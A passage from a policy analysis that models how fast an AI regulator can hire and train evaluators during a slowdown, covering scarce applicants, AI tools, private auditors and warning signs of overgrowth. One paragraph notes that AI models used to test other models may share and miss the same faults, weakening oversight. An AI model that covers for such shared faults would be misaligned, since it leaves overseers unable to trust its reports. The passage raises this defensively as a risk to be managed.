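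Suppose again that a newcomer does 40 per cent of a trained evaluator's work and takes up a quarter of a trained colleague's time. A regulator that starts with 50 evaluators and grows by 35 per cent then does the work of about 48 trained people in its first year. If it grows by 80 per cent, it does the work of about 52. Hiring twice as many recruits adds the work of fewer than four people, because almost all the useful work still comes from the original staff.

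The growth rate matters much more in the second year, when effective capacity is about 65 trained people at the lower rate and 93 at the higher. A regulator that starts with 200 staff has an effective capacity of about 194 in its first year, even at the lower rate. For a one-year slowdown, assembling the founding staff and getting them security clearances beforehand would therefore achieve far more than hiring quickly after the slowdown began.

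All these figures assume that recruits arrive at the start of each year. If the regulator spends its first six months getting permission to hire and finding people, a two-year slowdown leaves 18 months for growth. It would then end with about 78 evaluators at the lower rate or 121 at the higher, instead of 91 or 162. Hiring evaluators who need the highest security clearances would take even longer.

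### If applicants are scarce

The formula assumes that the regulator can find as many good recruits as its staff can train. At 35 per cent growth, it would need about 53 new evaluators over two years, and at 80 per cent about 126. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that top AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, so even 126 recruits would be only about 2.5 per cent of them. Universities and nonprofits also have suitable people.

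But most of those researchers don't want a government job, and some couldn't get a clearance. The same work quotes David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI research lab, who thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted to develop a frontier model "with a giant dollar amount of compute". Evaluators don't need to be able to build a frontier model, so the pool of possible recruits is larger than that, but the number of people who could lead the hardest evaluations may be about that small.

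If only 15 suitable people accept job offers each year and 10 per cent of staff leave, a regulator that starts with 50 evaluators would have 60 after one year and 69 after two. If 20 per cent leave, it would have 55 and then 59. More teaching time would not change these numbers. To grow faster, the regulator would need better pay, quicker offers or permission to hire foreign citizens. A regulator with plenty of applicants should spend its effort on training instead.

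A slowdown might not bring more applicants, so a government should plan for a shortage of them but keep approved posts and money ready in case applications rise.

### Could AI tools replace some of the growth?

AI tools could let a small staff do much more. Suppose evaluators spend 60 per cent of their time running tests and writing up results, and tools make this three times as fast. The same work would then take 60 per cent as long, so 50 evaluators could do the work of 83. That is a bigger gain than a year of hiring would bring. But if judging the results still takes as long as before, even instant testing and writing up could raise output to only two and a half times its current level.

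Governments have been slow to adopt such tools. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, blamed scarce technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems and officials' reluctance to take risks. The Defense Department accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies had relatively little experience. These findings date from April 2025. A new regulator staffed by AI specialists and free of old systems should find adoption easier than most agencies do.

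Vaintrob also warned that rushing to adopt AI in a crisis could leave too little time for testing, and that relying on AI could weaken the government's oversight of the companies that make it. An evaluator who uses an AI model to test its successor or another company's model may miss faults that the two models share. The regulator would need to test its AI tools on models with known problems and have people redo a sample of the tools' work.

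Tools might also make training easier by answering recruits' routine questions, but they could take over the simple cases from which recruits now learn. It is too early to say whether *k* would rise or fall, so a government shouldn't use the prospect of better tools as a reason to plan to train fewer evaluators.

### A small core with outside evaluators

A regulator might instead employ a few experts and let private auditors do most of the testing. Under the draft American bill, which takes this approach, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to hire a licensed auditor (Cybersecurity Dive). But the draft wouldn't make them follow the auditor's recommendations, Transformer reported. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials could still check compliance (MeriTalk's *White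 House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*).

Stein and colleagues support part of this idea. They think private auditors could check companies' management and security, and run standard tests that need no access to a model's inner workings. But they want public bodies to take part directly in tests that involve dangerous capabilities, secret information or deeper access to the model. This would relieve public evaluators of routine work but leave them with the tests that are hardest to teach.

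Stein and colleagues also found that public bodies need fewer staff when they only oversee private auditors. They counted fewer than 30 people for company accounts, compared with 1,200 for medical devices. However, the accounting figure probably leaves out the nonprofit board that inspects audit firms, and that board had around 500 staff by 2008. A small government staff may therefore depend on a large inspectorate elsewhere.

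The limits on supervising contractors apply here too, so a core of 30 experts might be able to oversee only about 48 outside evaluators. A small team is also more easily weakened by departures. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports a plan to move three senior officials out of the US centre, and losing three people would take a tenth of a 30-person core. A core of this size could suit a regulator that checks a sample of companies' tests, but it would struggle to investigate several serious incidents at once.

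### Signs that growth is too fast

A regulator can't know in advance how fast it can sustainably grow, but it can watch for signs that it is growing too fast. The warning levels below come from the growth formula and the agencies' experience. They are judgements that nobody has tested on an AI regulator, and they apply only to evaluators.

| Sign | Warning level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators with less than a year's service | More than a third | A third is the share when every two people who stay train one newcomer |
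| Experienced evaluators' time spent teaching | More than a quarter | At this level, each of them is already training one newcomer a year |
| Recruits waiting for full vetting | Rising for two quarters, or any check likely to outlast probation | The agency may have to keep unsuitable people or use a slow dismissal process |
| Newcomers' work that no experienced evaluator has reviewed | Any finding used in a formal decision | A missed danger may leave no visible trace |

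The immigration agency ICE probably exceeded the first two levels during its hiring surge, and its vetting backlog was far above normal. The regulator should watch these measures together, because managers can improve one by making another worse. For example, they can reduce teaching time by letting newcomers work without review.

A high share of newcomers is normal in a regulator's first year, so the other measures are more informative then. A high share is less worrying if the newcomers have tested frontier models before, as many of the UK institute's had. If after several months newcomers still find far fewer hidden faults in test models than experienced evaluators do, the regulator is hiring people faster than it can train them.

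It could then stop taking on new evaluators for three months while it finished training those already hired and cleared the backlog of reviews. A regulator with 50 evaluators, growing by 35 per cent a year, would grow by about four fewer people as a result. It should keep interviewing during the pause, since good candidates are hard to find again.
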